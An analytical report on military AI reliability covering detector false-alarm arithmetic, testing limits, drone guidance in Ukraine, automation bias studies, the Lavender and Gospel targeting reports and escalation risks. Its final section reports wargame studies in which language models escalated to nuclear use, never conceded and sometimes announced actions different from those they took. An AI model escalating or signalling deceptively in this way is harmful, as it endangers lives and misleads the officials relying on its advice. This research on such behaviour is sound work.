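Even without an enemy's interference, most of a good detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a detector scans 10,000 objects, of which 200 (2%) are real targets. It flags 95% of the real targets (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of the other objects (its specificity).

| | Real target | Something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 190 | 490 | 680 |
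| No alarm | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |

Only 190 of the 680 alarms, about 28%, are right. The other 490 point at tractors, buses and sheds, and unless the people who review the alarms catch them, these become targets. In general, with sensitivity s, specificity c and a share b of real targets,

P(target | alarm) = s·b / (s·b + (1 − c)(1 − b)).

About 83% of the same detector's alarms would be correct if 20% of the objects were targets, but under 4% would be correct if only 0.2% were. An army that withdraws most of its vehicles from a district therefore makes alarms there less reliable without tampering with the detector. If it leaves decoys behind, the detector's specificity also falls. For 90% of alarms to be correct when 2% of objects are targets, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.8% at the same sensitivity.

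Reports of accuracy often omit the figures needed for this calculation. CSIS puts Zvook's "rate of false positives" at 1.6%. If this means that 1.6% of its alarms are false, its alarms are very reliable. If it means that 1.6% of harmless sounds set off an alarm, and one sound in a thousand is a threat, then only about 6% of alarms would be real, even if the network detected every threat.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

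The rule from the drone example, n ≈ 3/p, also applies to more modest claims. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the total to about 4,700.

Those trials must be independent, and testers can easily overcount them. Suppose they fly 30 sorties and take 100 images on each, for a total of 3,000. If light, height and terrain hardly change during a sortie, the recogniser may get all 100 images right or all 100 wrong. The 3,000 images then count as only about 30 trials, which is enough to claim only that the recogniser fails in fewer than about 10% of sorties.

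The result also holds only for the conditions tested. Four seasons, three kinds of terrain, and day and night make 24 combinations, so a separate claim for each would take some 72,000 trials. Engineers can run fewer trials if they have good reason to think that some conditions, such as spring and autumn, are alike. They can't do this against an enemy, because the calculation assumes that wartime cases come from the same population as the test cases, and an enemy chooses the cases. A red team therefore looks for the worst case instead of averaging over many ordinary ones. A research agenda would need to address separately what failure rate an army should demand.

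### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The best field evidence comes from drones that steer themselves over the last stretch of an attack. Kostiuk and colleagues describe the usual kit as a camera and a small computer beside the drone's normal electronics. The kit takes over where hills or jamming often cut the radio link. Simple kits follow contrast, while more advanced ones use a trained model to distinguish types of object and keep track of a target among clutter. Developers tune each kit to one airframe, so soldiers cannot swap kits between drones in the field.

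CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. The paper bases this on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, not on a controlled comparison, and success can mean a hit within a "reasonable radius" instead of on a chosen point. CSIS adds that one or two drones are now often enough for a task that used to take eight or nine. This does not independently confirm the hit rates, because it is roughly what they imply; a 12% chance of success means about eight attempts per hit. Breaking Defense (2025) repeats the three- to fourfold improvement, but its article draws on the CSIS paper's author, Kateryna Bondar, so it is not independent confirmation either.

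Several things besides the software could raise the rate. Commanders may give the expensive drones to their best crews. Analysts may leave out drones that crashed before the final approach. A fair comparison would assign guided and unguided drones at random to similar missions and count every launch, but few brigades would agree to that during a war.

Manufacturers' figures are even weaker evidence. According to the developer's figures, cited by CSIS, a Ukrainian kit called ZIR locks on to targets from 1 km away, follows vehicles at up to 64 km/h and hits to within about 90 cm. None of these figures measures how often the software mistakes a minivan for an armoured vehicle. The developer who spoke to The Christian Science Monitor had sold over 15,000 units of his software and could name three tanks that it had "definitely destroyed", along with many logistics targets. Even Ifri's field study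 relies on a manufacturer's website when it calls computer vision reliable for the final strike. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) likewise repeats the developers' descriptions of what Russia's Tyuvik attack drone can do.

Armies' choices are better evidence that the guidance is useful. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, a small fraction of the nearly two million drones it built that year. According to the newsletter Trench Art, AI guidance came into wide use on short-range drones in 2025 and on mid-range ones in 2026. A defence source told Janes (2026) that in three months Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, munitions with a range of over 200 km, most of them with AI guidance. The Hornet figure comes from one unnamed source, but an army short of money is unlikely to keep buying guidance that makes no difference.

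Effective AI guidance can still steer a drone to the wrong target. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot described a 20-kilometre strike that would have been impossible without AI assistance. The target "appeared to be" a Russian tank. If it was something else, the guidance would have steered the drone to it just as accurately.

Kostiuk and colleagues are independent of the manufacturers, but a NATO command supported their study, which also relies heavily on interviews. They conclude that limits in communication and reliability still favour small teams of people and machines over autonomous swarms. This conclusion fits the rest of the evidence better than the boldest sales claims do.

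### Language models and the missing error rate

Most public accounts of language models in defence tasks don't measure accuracy. During the African Lion exercise in Morocco in May 2026, American staff used Maven, the Pentagon's AI platform for battlefield data. Sources in CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) said users asked it questions in plain English through Claude. A lieutenant colonel told CBS that a decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier took three minutes. He was describing one drill he took part in, and the report gives no count of wrong or missing facts in the model's answers.

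The US Air Force's DASH experiments, which test AI for battle management, have produced similar claims. The headline of *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack* (Osborn, 2026) gives the improvement as ten minutes to ten seconds. The colonel in charge says his team wanted to learn about the quality of the AI, among other things, and that "all of the hypotheses" turned out to be true. But quality has to be reported as a number, not as a confirmed hypothesis, and his remarks do not include one.

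Griselda, a Ukrainian system that transcribes and analyses intercepted calls and chat messages, cuts human labour by 99%, by its founder's estimate. That estimate doesn't measure how reliable the resulting intelligence is. Russian soldiers who suspect that someone is listening can lie on the radio, and even a perfect transcript would then contain false information.

An error rate would not be hard to define. Evaluators could take old cases whose facts are now known, give a model only the reports available at the time, and ask the same questions many times. They would count invented facts, omissions and changed answers, then repeat the test with false reports mixed in. If analysts worked on the same cases, evaluators could also see whether the three minutes led to worse results.

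### When tested systems fail together

Armies rarely use one AI system on its own, and Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that new failures can emerge when components interact. This can happen even when every component does what its makers promised.

Suppose a drone has a safety lock that stops it from firing at any vehicle with a friendly transponder. The lock and a new jammer that blocks enemy radio each pass their tests. If the two operate in the same valley, the jammer may drown out the transponders, leaving the lock with no signal to react to. Kostiuk and colleagues report that jammers can interrupt friendly communications and collapse friendly networks, and that avoiding this often takes coordination down to platoon level.

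Zvook shows a less obvious dependence between sensors. Its microphones work well enough that Ukraine keeps many radars off until there is an acoustic alert, because a radar's emissions might invite a Russian attack. Suppose the microphones and radar would each catch 90% of incoming drones, and their misses are independent. If both ran all the time, together they would miss about 1%. If the radar starts only after an acoustic alert, they miss at least 10%. This arrangement may still be wise, since a destroyed radar catches nothing, but testing the two sensors separately would not reveal the additional misses.

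A second detector helps less the more it shares the first one's errors. If a second detector with the same 95% figures rechecks the 680 alarms from the earlier example, and its errors are unrelated to the first's, about 205 alarms remain and 88% of them are right. If both were trained on the same images, the second may confirm most of the 490 false alarms. Officers would then see the two systems agree and trust the same wrong answers more. Afina and Mannsperger describe how a planted false detection could grow into an intelligence assessment and spread through allied networks before anyone finds the error.

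The US Army is now connecting systems quickly. Its Operation Jailbreak, which ran from May to August 2026, brought companies together to make their drones, sensors, weapons and command software exchange data. The final event involved 70 companies and more than 150 pieces of technology, according to Military Times' *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* (2026). That makes over 11,000 possible pairs, though most would never interact. Within 30 days of the first event, the Army began fielding integrations with troops in the US Central Command area, which includes the Middle East. That left little time to find out which pairs could affect reliability. Military Times reports no failure, and soldiers also made errors when they had to carry information between incompatible systems by hand.

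More software also gives an attacker more targets. The Army wants AI agents to defend its networks, but an official in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) acknowledged that vulnerable agents would leave those networks more exposed. The Air Force has a partial remedy for the integration problem. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes government-owned software that runs competing companies' tools in one test environment, where engineers could look for conflicts between the tools before soldiers use them.

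### Why an update can void a test

Afina and Mannsperger describe a company that installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers and did not check that the installation was complete. The result was catastrophic within 45 minutes of the start of trading. The details match those of Knight Capital, an American broker that lost more than $400 million in 2012 when orders meant for the new software triggered old code on the eighth server. A fleet of drones running different software versions risks the same kind of accident.

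Changes to a neural network are harder to verify than changes to ordinary software, where an engineer can often change one function and show that the rest is unaffected. Retraining a network on pictures of snow adjusts weights that it also uses for sand, so improving its winter score may lower its summer score. Strictly speaking, 3,000 successful flight trials are evidence only about the version tested, and the retrained version has no trial evidence yet.

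Military systems need updates because the enemy keeps learning, which makes an unchanged system less reliable. If Zvook's team waited for 3,000 fresh trials before training its stations to recognize the sound of a new missile, people would die in the meantime. A faster method is to run the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes and examine only the cases where they disagree. If they differ on 40 scenes out of 3,000, specialists can inspect those 40 in an afternoon, then release the update to a few units first, with the old version ready to reinstall. This catches many of the errors an update introduces by accident, but it cannot show how the new version will handle the enemy's next tactic, because the recordings contain only earlier ones.

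## Human judgement when machines propose targets and plans

When tests cannot rule out wrong targets, armies usually rely on a person to catch them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" (carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). In October, UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, warned that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in war (dpa-AFX). Both statements could be true, because a person can be in the loop but have little left to decide.

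### Where the person stands

People can control a machine's use of force from three positions:

- Deciding each action: the machine finds or proposes a target, and nothing happens until a person approves. This is a "human in the loop".
- Supervising with a veto: the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. This is a "human on the loop".
- Setting limits beforehand: a person fixes the area, the period and the kinds of target, and the machine then acts alone within those limits.

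If the operator falls asleep, an attack that needs their approval will not happen, but one that they can only veto will go ahead. When a commander sets limits beforehand instead, the main danger is that the commander's knowledge goes out of date. For example, a commander who permits attacks on vehicles in a valley for six hours is relying on what they knew about the valley at the start.

The same weapon can move between these positions. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each attack. A change in procedure could remove that approval without any outwardly visible change to the drone.

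Decision-support software formally leaves the decision to a person, but it influences which options that person sees. A commander who picks one of three proposed plans never sees a fourth that the software discarded. Plans are also harder to check than targets. An officer can compare a target with a recent photograph, but a plan depends on dozens of assumptions about fuel, weather and the enemy.

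### The American directive

"Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment" are standards for whether a person's role is adequate, but neither has an agreed definition. Campaigners and many governments use the first, usually to mean that someone understands the weapon, knows the situation and can intervene. The second, which the United States uses, concerns judgement over the use of force, which a commander can exercise before launch. An officer who studies the shipping in a strait and then releases an autonomous sea drone for six hours has exercised judgement, but has no control over what it hits in the fifth hour. Just Security reports that in 2016 the US mission to the UN described its phrase as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement varies with the setting.

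The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" comes from Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise that judgment. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects, and weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected.

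Those selected targets may form a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a swarm of drones sets out to attack such a formation, but 20 minutes later the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one, or whether that would count as a new selection, which a person must make.

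Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon's directive leaves open what "appropriate" means and who decides. It also noted that the new edition dropped the word "shall", which indicates a legal obligation. The missing definition probably matters more, since the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy even if it contains "shall".

The directive leaves a larger gap for decision support because it excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". That presumably covers software that only proposes targets, though the directive does not mention it. If so, the requirement that staff be able to audit and explain the technology applies to the image recogniser in a drone but not to the program that proposed a house as a target.

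The text may already be out of date, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. Separately, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. NDTV reports that the new edition describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would then veto attacks instead of approving them. The passage is in a chapter on the future of targeting and does not order anyone to field such a system. The doctrine warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" but does not supply the ethical guidelines it calls for.

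### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People may follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot missile batteries killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces these accidents partly to failures in the automated identification of aircraft and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

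Their own experiment involved about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds per picture. In most of these rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could change their answer. The adviser was an AI or a human analyst, and was either extensively tested or still in training. Its advice was right or wrong at random.

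Among people who received AI advice, the predicted chance of switching answers was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Their evidence for overconfidence is indirect, because they count every switch, including switches to the right answer. Participants also had good reason to listen to advice, since they got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance.

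A newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), distinguishes between responses to good and bad AI advice. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of the trials counted, against 9.0% for the comparison group. In trials where the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

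Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when far more people had used a chatbot. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high. It is meant to cover only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, about 524 of which should have come with AI advice, and the study counts 516. It therefore seems to include many rounds in which the AI confirmed the cadet's first answer.

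Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was labelled "extensively tested" (8.5% of rounds against 4.6%), while the label made little difference to the public. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the label is accurate. But both kinds of adviser in the experiment were wrong equally often, so this habit could harm an army whose suppliers exaggerate their testing.

Neither experiment used serving officers or measured errors of omission, which matter most when a person can only veto a machine's proposals. Kahn and colleagues cite Paul Lushenko's survey work on the US military, which found people who trust AI in theory but are conservative about how it should be used. Such surveys measure attitudes, and a tired officer may approve a proposal that he would reject in a questionnaire.

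### From 100 proposals to 500

Suppose software proposes 100 targets a day, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer who works ten hours has six minutes for each. If she catches 6 of the 10 errors and never rejects a correct target, she approves 94 targets, of which 4 are wrong.

The software now proposes 500 targets a day, of which 50 are wrong, and the staff stays the same.

| Proposals | Wrong | Time for each | Errors caught | Wrong targets approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
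|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6 minutes | 60% | 4 | 4.3% |
| 500 | 50 | 72 seconds | 60% | 20 | 4.3% |
| 500 | 50 | 72 seconds | 30% | 35 | 7.2% |

If a machine proposes N targets, a share e of them are errors, and the reviewer catches a share c of those errors, then N·e·(1 − c) errors are approved. Suppose the proposals contain 10 errors and the reviewer catches 60% of them, so 4 are approved. If the number of proposals rises fivefold at the same error rate and the catch rate falls to 30%, 35 of the 50 errors are approved, almost nine times as many. To keep wrong approvals at 4, the reviewer would have to catch 46 of the 50 errors with a fifth of the time per target.

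Even if better software gets only 2% of the 500 proposals wrong, a reviewer who still catches 30% of the errors will let 7 wrong targets through. The average approved target is then much less likely to be a mistake, but more people are attacked by mistake each day than under the slower, less accurate system. The catch rate may also fall further. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people miss more of an aid's errors when it is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

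The 30% is an assumption, but the change in workload is realistic. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. That comparison measures output and doesn't show how many errors either group caught. An army could measure its catch rate by adding proposals it knows to be wrong to the queue during exercises, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons.

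### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known claims about human review in wartime concern Israel's campaign in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender, which rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and at one point marked about 37,000 people. A related system, Gospel, proposes buildings as targets.

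One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. Sources said the main check was whether the target was a man, and that the army approved wide use of Lavender because it had checked a sample of several hundred cases by hand and found the system right about 90% of the time. If 10% of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly included, that would be 3,700 people. This figure can't show how many people Israel killed by mistake, because nobody outside the army has checked the sample and the number of listed people the army attacked is unknown.

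The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. It has been more open about Gospel, which its website described in November 2023 as a system that recommends targets to an analyst. The stated aim was a complete match between the recommendation and the analyst's identification, which could happen because analysts check carefully or because they approve every recommendation.

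Drawing on a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports that operators had only seconds to review each target "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If so, the main decision would rest with whoever set the threshold rather than with the reviewer, since a lower threshold puts more civilians on the list before any review begins. The two accounts may also describe different units or months. To judge between them, outsiders would need timestamped records of approvals and refusals, the thresholds in force on each date, and findings about who was hit. Israel has not published such records.

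### Is a person's approval enough?

Defenders of these systems argue that the software only proposes, a person approves, and the law of war applies to people, so the resulting attack is as lawful as any other. The law partly supports this, since it sets no minimum length for a review and judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. But the argument also depends on the person having enough time and information, being able to refuse, and being held accountable for the result.

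How much time is enough to review a proposed target depends on how urgent the threat is. If a rocket will land within a minute, a 20-second look may be all that is feasible. If a house has been on a list for three days, there is time to consult a second source or send a drone past again, and fast software does not make those precautions less feasible.

More review time helps little if the reviewer has no independent information. Suppose the software lists a man as a target because his phone was often near known fighters, but he had lent the phone to his cousin. A reviewer who spends an hour on the same phone records will probably reach the same conclusion, while a photograph or a human source might quickly reveal the error.

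An officer who has the authority to refuse a proposed target may still find refusing riskier than approving. If the officer rejects a real rocket crew, that crew may kill soldiers the next day and everyone will know who rejected the target, whereas a mistaken approval may never come to light. Superiors may also expect a certain number of targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that organisations can instruct staff, through their procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting error is then the organisation's rather than a biased operator's. The refusal rate is a simple check on whether review is working. If one in ten of 500 proposals is wrong and reviewers approve them all, they have missed 50 errors.

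The assumption about responsibility is the weakest of the four. A state answers for unlawful attacks by its forces whatever software they used, but convicting an individual of a war crime generally requires proof of intent or knowledge, though some courts accept recklessness. A lieutenant who had 72 seconds to decide and a convincing display to go on may have acted without intent, knowledge or recklessness. The senior officers who set the threshold, the staffing and the pace had far more influence over the error rate, but they may not have approved any particular strike.

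Human approval can be sufficient evidence that a strike is lawful when several analysts have checked it over two days against separate sources, but it is poor evidence when one person approves hundreds of targets a day from a single screen.

### The ICRC and the case for machines

Mother Jones reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on using autonomous weapons against people and for limiting their use to military objectives. Its 2021 position would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and restrict the area, duration and scale of use of other autonomous weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover a system like Lavender if people approve each name. The organisation believes decision-support software should assist human legal judgement without replacing it.

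The opposing case is that people make terrible mistakes which machines could prevent. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine with no fear for its own life can hold fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's inquiry supports the narrower claim that the system's data correctly showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported that it was descending. Still, relying more on that data might have saved everyone on board.

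The ICRC's proposal to keep autonomous weapons from attacking people would still allow software that warns a crew they are about to hit an airliner. Software that finds targets is harder to agree on. If it saves analysts half their time, civilians benefit when the army spends that time on checks, but if the army uses it to find more targets, civilian deaths can rise even as the error rate falls.

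### What carries over from civilian oversight

Researchers in medicine and aviation have studied automation bias for decades, and some of their lessons should apply to armies. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations are less reliable, because simplistic or very demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A targeting cell could apply this by having reviewers record their own assessment before they see the machine's. That would take time, which is a good reason to limit the number of proposals to what the staff can examine.

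Other civilian safeguards depend on conditions that war removes. People overseeing a lending program can safely hold a doubtful application for a week, but a battery under fire may lose people while it waits. Errors are also as hard for a targeting officer to discover as for a drone's developers. A strike may leave only a collapsed building, and people on a target list cannot complain because they do not know they are on it.

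Secrecy keeps the remaining evidence from outsiders. NDTV reports that the Pentagon is investigating a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. The report does not establish whether AI was involved. An inquiry could determine this if the military kept a record of what the software proposed and what the reviewers saw, but researchers could learn from that record only if the Pentagon released it. The main experiments on automation bias in targeting still test civilians and cadets using pictures of aeroplanes.

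## How military AI could start or widen a war

Two rival armies each use software to protect their aircraft. Army A's program detects more enemy missiles within range of its main air base and recommends spreading the aircraft over several smaller airfields, which is sound advice. Army B's program was trained on data from past wars, in which air forces often dispersed before they attacked, so it flags the movement as a warning sign and recommends moving missiles forward. Army A's program then counts those missiles as a further threat. By evening, each side has evidence that the other is preparing for war, even though both programs work as their developers intended and would pass any test that one army ran alone.

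In 2024 the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly approved a draft resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against. The draft listed miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

### When two cautious systems meet

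In the first half of the twentieth century, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races as two states reacting to each other's weapons. The same idea applies to two military software systems, A and B, that react to each other's moves. If A's response is a times the size of the move that provoked it, and B's is b times the size, each full exchange multiplies the level of military activity by a × b. The exchange dies out if this product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

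Suppose army A's system answers each move with one 1.3 times as large (a = 1.3), and army B's system answers with one 0.7 times as large (b = 0.7). The product is 0.91, so after ten exchanges activity has fallen to 39% of its starting level. If B's engineers raise b to 0.9, their system still answers every move with a smaller one, and they could honestly call it restrained. But the product is now 1.17, so after ten exchanges activity has grown to almost five times its starting level. Neither army can calculate the product, because each keeps its own figure secret.

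Real systems follow more complicated rules, and people can interrupt them if they have time. But if each round of action and response takes two seconds, ten rounds take only twenty. Stock exchanges partly address this problem by halting trading when prices fall too fast. They can do so because every trader is subject to the exchange's rules, but no one can halt the software of two hostile armies at once.

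### Less time to decide

In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary for the RSIS institute in Singapore, Mennesson and Harjani (2026) warn that AI's fast output leaves less time for deliberation and diplomacy. The reason is not immediately obvious, since a staff that finishes its analysis in two minutes instead of ten has eight more minutes to think.

But the rival also gets faster. If B once needed an hour to find and hit one of A's missile launchers and now needs 15 minutes, A loses 45 minutes and gains only eight. A's government may respond by authorizing local commanders in advance to fire, or by letting software fire. The people who set those rules are then deciding when to fire before they know how the crisis will begin.

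### Misread signals

In a crisis, governments communicate partly by moving their forces. Turning a ship back can signal an offer to talk, but only if the other side believes a leader ordered the turn. If software might have chosen the course, the other side has to guess whether the turn was a signal. A drone that crosses a border could be a deliberate probe, a navigation error or the result of jamming, and a government that did order the flight can blame a malfunction.

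Automation can also make a threat more believable, which gives leaders a reason to automate. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz that suggest nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. But a leader who gives up control to be believed also gives up the ability to back down if the warning that triggers the system is false.

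### Fear of a disarming strike

Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed rival has a strong incentive to strike first or enter an arms race. It depends largely on each side expecting to have enough weapons left after an attack to retaliate. States hide some of these weapons on mobile launchers and submarines. AI that searches satellite images and other sensor data could make them easier to find.

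The table below is for a state with 40 mobile launchers and assumes that the rival's chance of destroying each one is independent of what happens to the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | About 0.01% |
| 95% | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |

An apparently modest technical gain, from finding 80% of a state's launchers to finding 95%, turns a hopeless attack into one that a reckless government might consider. The threatened state may then build more launchers, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack, before it can confirm the report. It may do this even if its rival can really find only 50%, because it has to plan for what the rival might be able to do. No public evidence shows that any state can find nearly all of another's launchers, and the decoys that fool image recognition in Ukraine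 would also work against a search for launchers.

### A lower cost of using force

A government that sends drones instead of pilots does not risk having them killed or captured, so it may use force in disputes where it would otherwise hold back. But losing a drone creates less pressure to retaliate than losing a pilot. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due. He said killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

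Both effects can occur together. If drones triple the number of incidents between two states and halve the chance that each one leads to war, the overall risk still rises by half. Nobody has good estimates of either number, because such incidents are recent and governments conceal many of them.

### The chance of a false alarm in a 30-day crisis

Some of the risk comes from the length of a crisis rather than its intensity. Imagine that two rivals each have a warning system with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day. Over 30 days, there are 60 chances for something to go wrong:

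P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45%

The 1% is an illustration, since states do not publish the real rates. The formula also assumes that an alarm on one day, or on one side, makes no other alarm more or less likely, but real alarms tend to come in groups. A faulty chip can cause three in a week, and an unusual angle of the sun can affect the same satellite several days running. If the daily rate stays at 1%, grouping makes a month without alarms more likely, but it also makes the months with alarms more dangerous, because officers may take a second alarm as confirmation of the first.

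Each side's alarms can also set off the other's. If one side reacts to a false alarm by fuelling missiles, the other side's sensors detect real preparations and trigger an accurate warning, even though the danger began with an error.

Most alarms do not lead to attacks, because people check them. In 1979 American computers displayed a massive Soviet attack after someone ran a training scenario on the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were incoming. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had no proof that the alarm was false, but he reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. A leader who receives a warning can also wait, or use a hotline to ask the other side.

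As with target detectors, a second sensor helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a separate radar wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms, the chance of a confirmed false alarm during the 30 days is about 0.6%. If it wrongly confirms 20%, for instance because the same software processes both sets of data, the chance is about 11%. A program that combines satellite and radar data into a single threat score could therefore remove the check that worked in 1979, even if the score is more accurate on an average day.

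### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test what language models do when they advise or play governments. In each simulation in a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, one model played all eight nations over 14 turns. The nations could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. The study tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five showed statistically significant initial escalation, some of it sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare.

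The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how models and teams drawn from 214 national-security experts handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China. In later descriptions of the result, Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, write only that the models can be more aggressive and that changes to the scenario affect their answers. The game had no nuclear options, so the results don't show how either group would treat nuclear weapons.

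Payne, who works at King's College London, tested newer models in longer games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

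Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of a game against itself. Payne reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Level reached, out of 14 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of a strategic strike or higher | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

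Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of the games. Signalling means alerts, posturing and demonstrations, with no weapon used. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, which it did by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 also reached strategic nuclear war in two games. Payne's main text attributes the final step to the accident rule, but some of his footnotes say the model chose it. Either way, the model had itself escalated to a very high level, choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

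GPT-5.2 escalated more often when a game had a deadline. It reached the tactical level in all eight games with a deadline and won six of them, compared with one of six games without a deadline, none of which it won. In one of the deadline games, its opponent Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often announced stronger actions than it took, and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack instead. Gemini's knowledge of its rival's past behaviour was accurate, but relying on it was dangerous because the deadline had changed that behaviour.

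None of the models ever chose any of the eight options for conceding something, even when they were losing badly. The most conciliatory action they took was returning to the starting position, in about 7% of choices. Payne also found that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance.

Nobody appears to have replicated Payne's games. The nearest later comparison is by Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that sells AI services to the Pentagon. They wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and, in many cases, the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview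 had the highest share of answers choosing nuclear use, at 1.9%, but also the highest share choosing not to escalate at all, at 58%.

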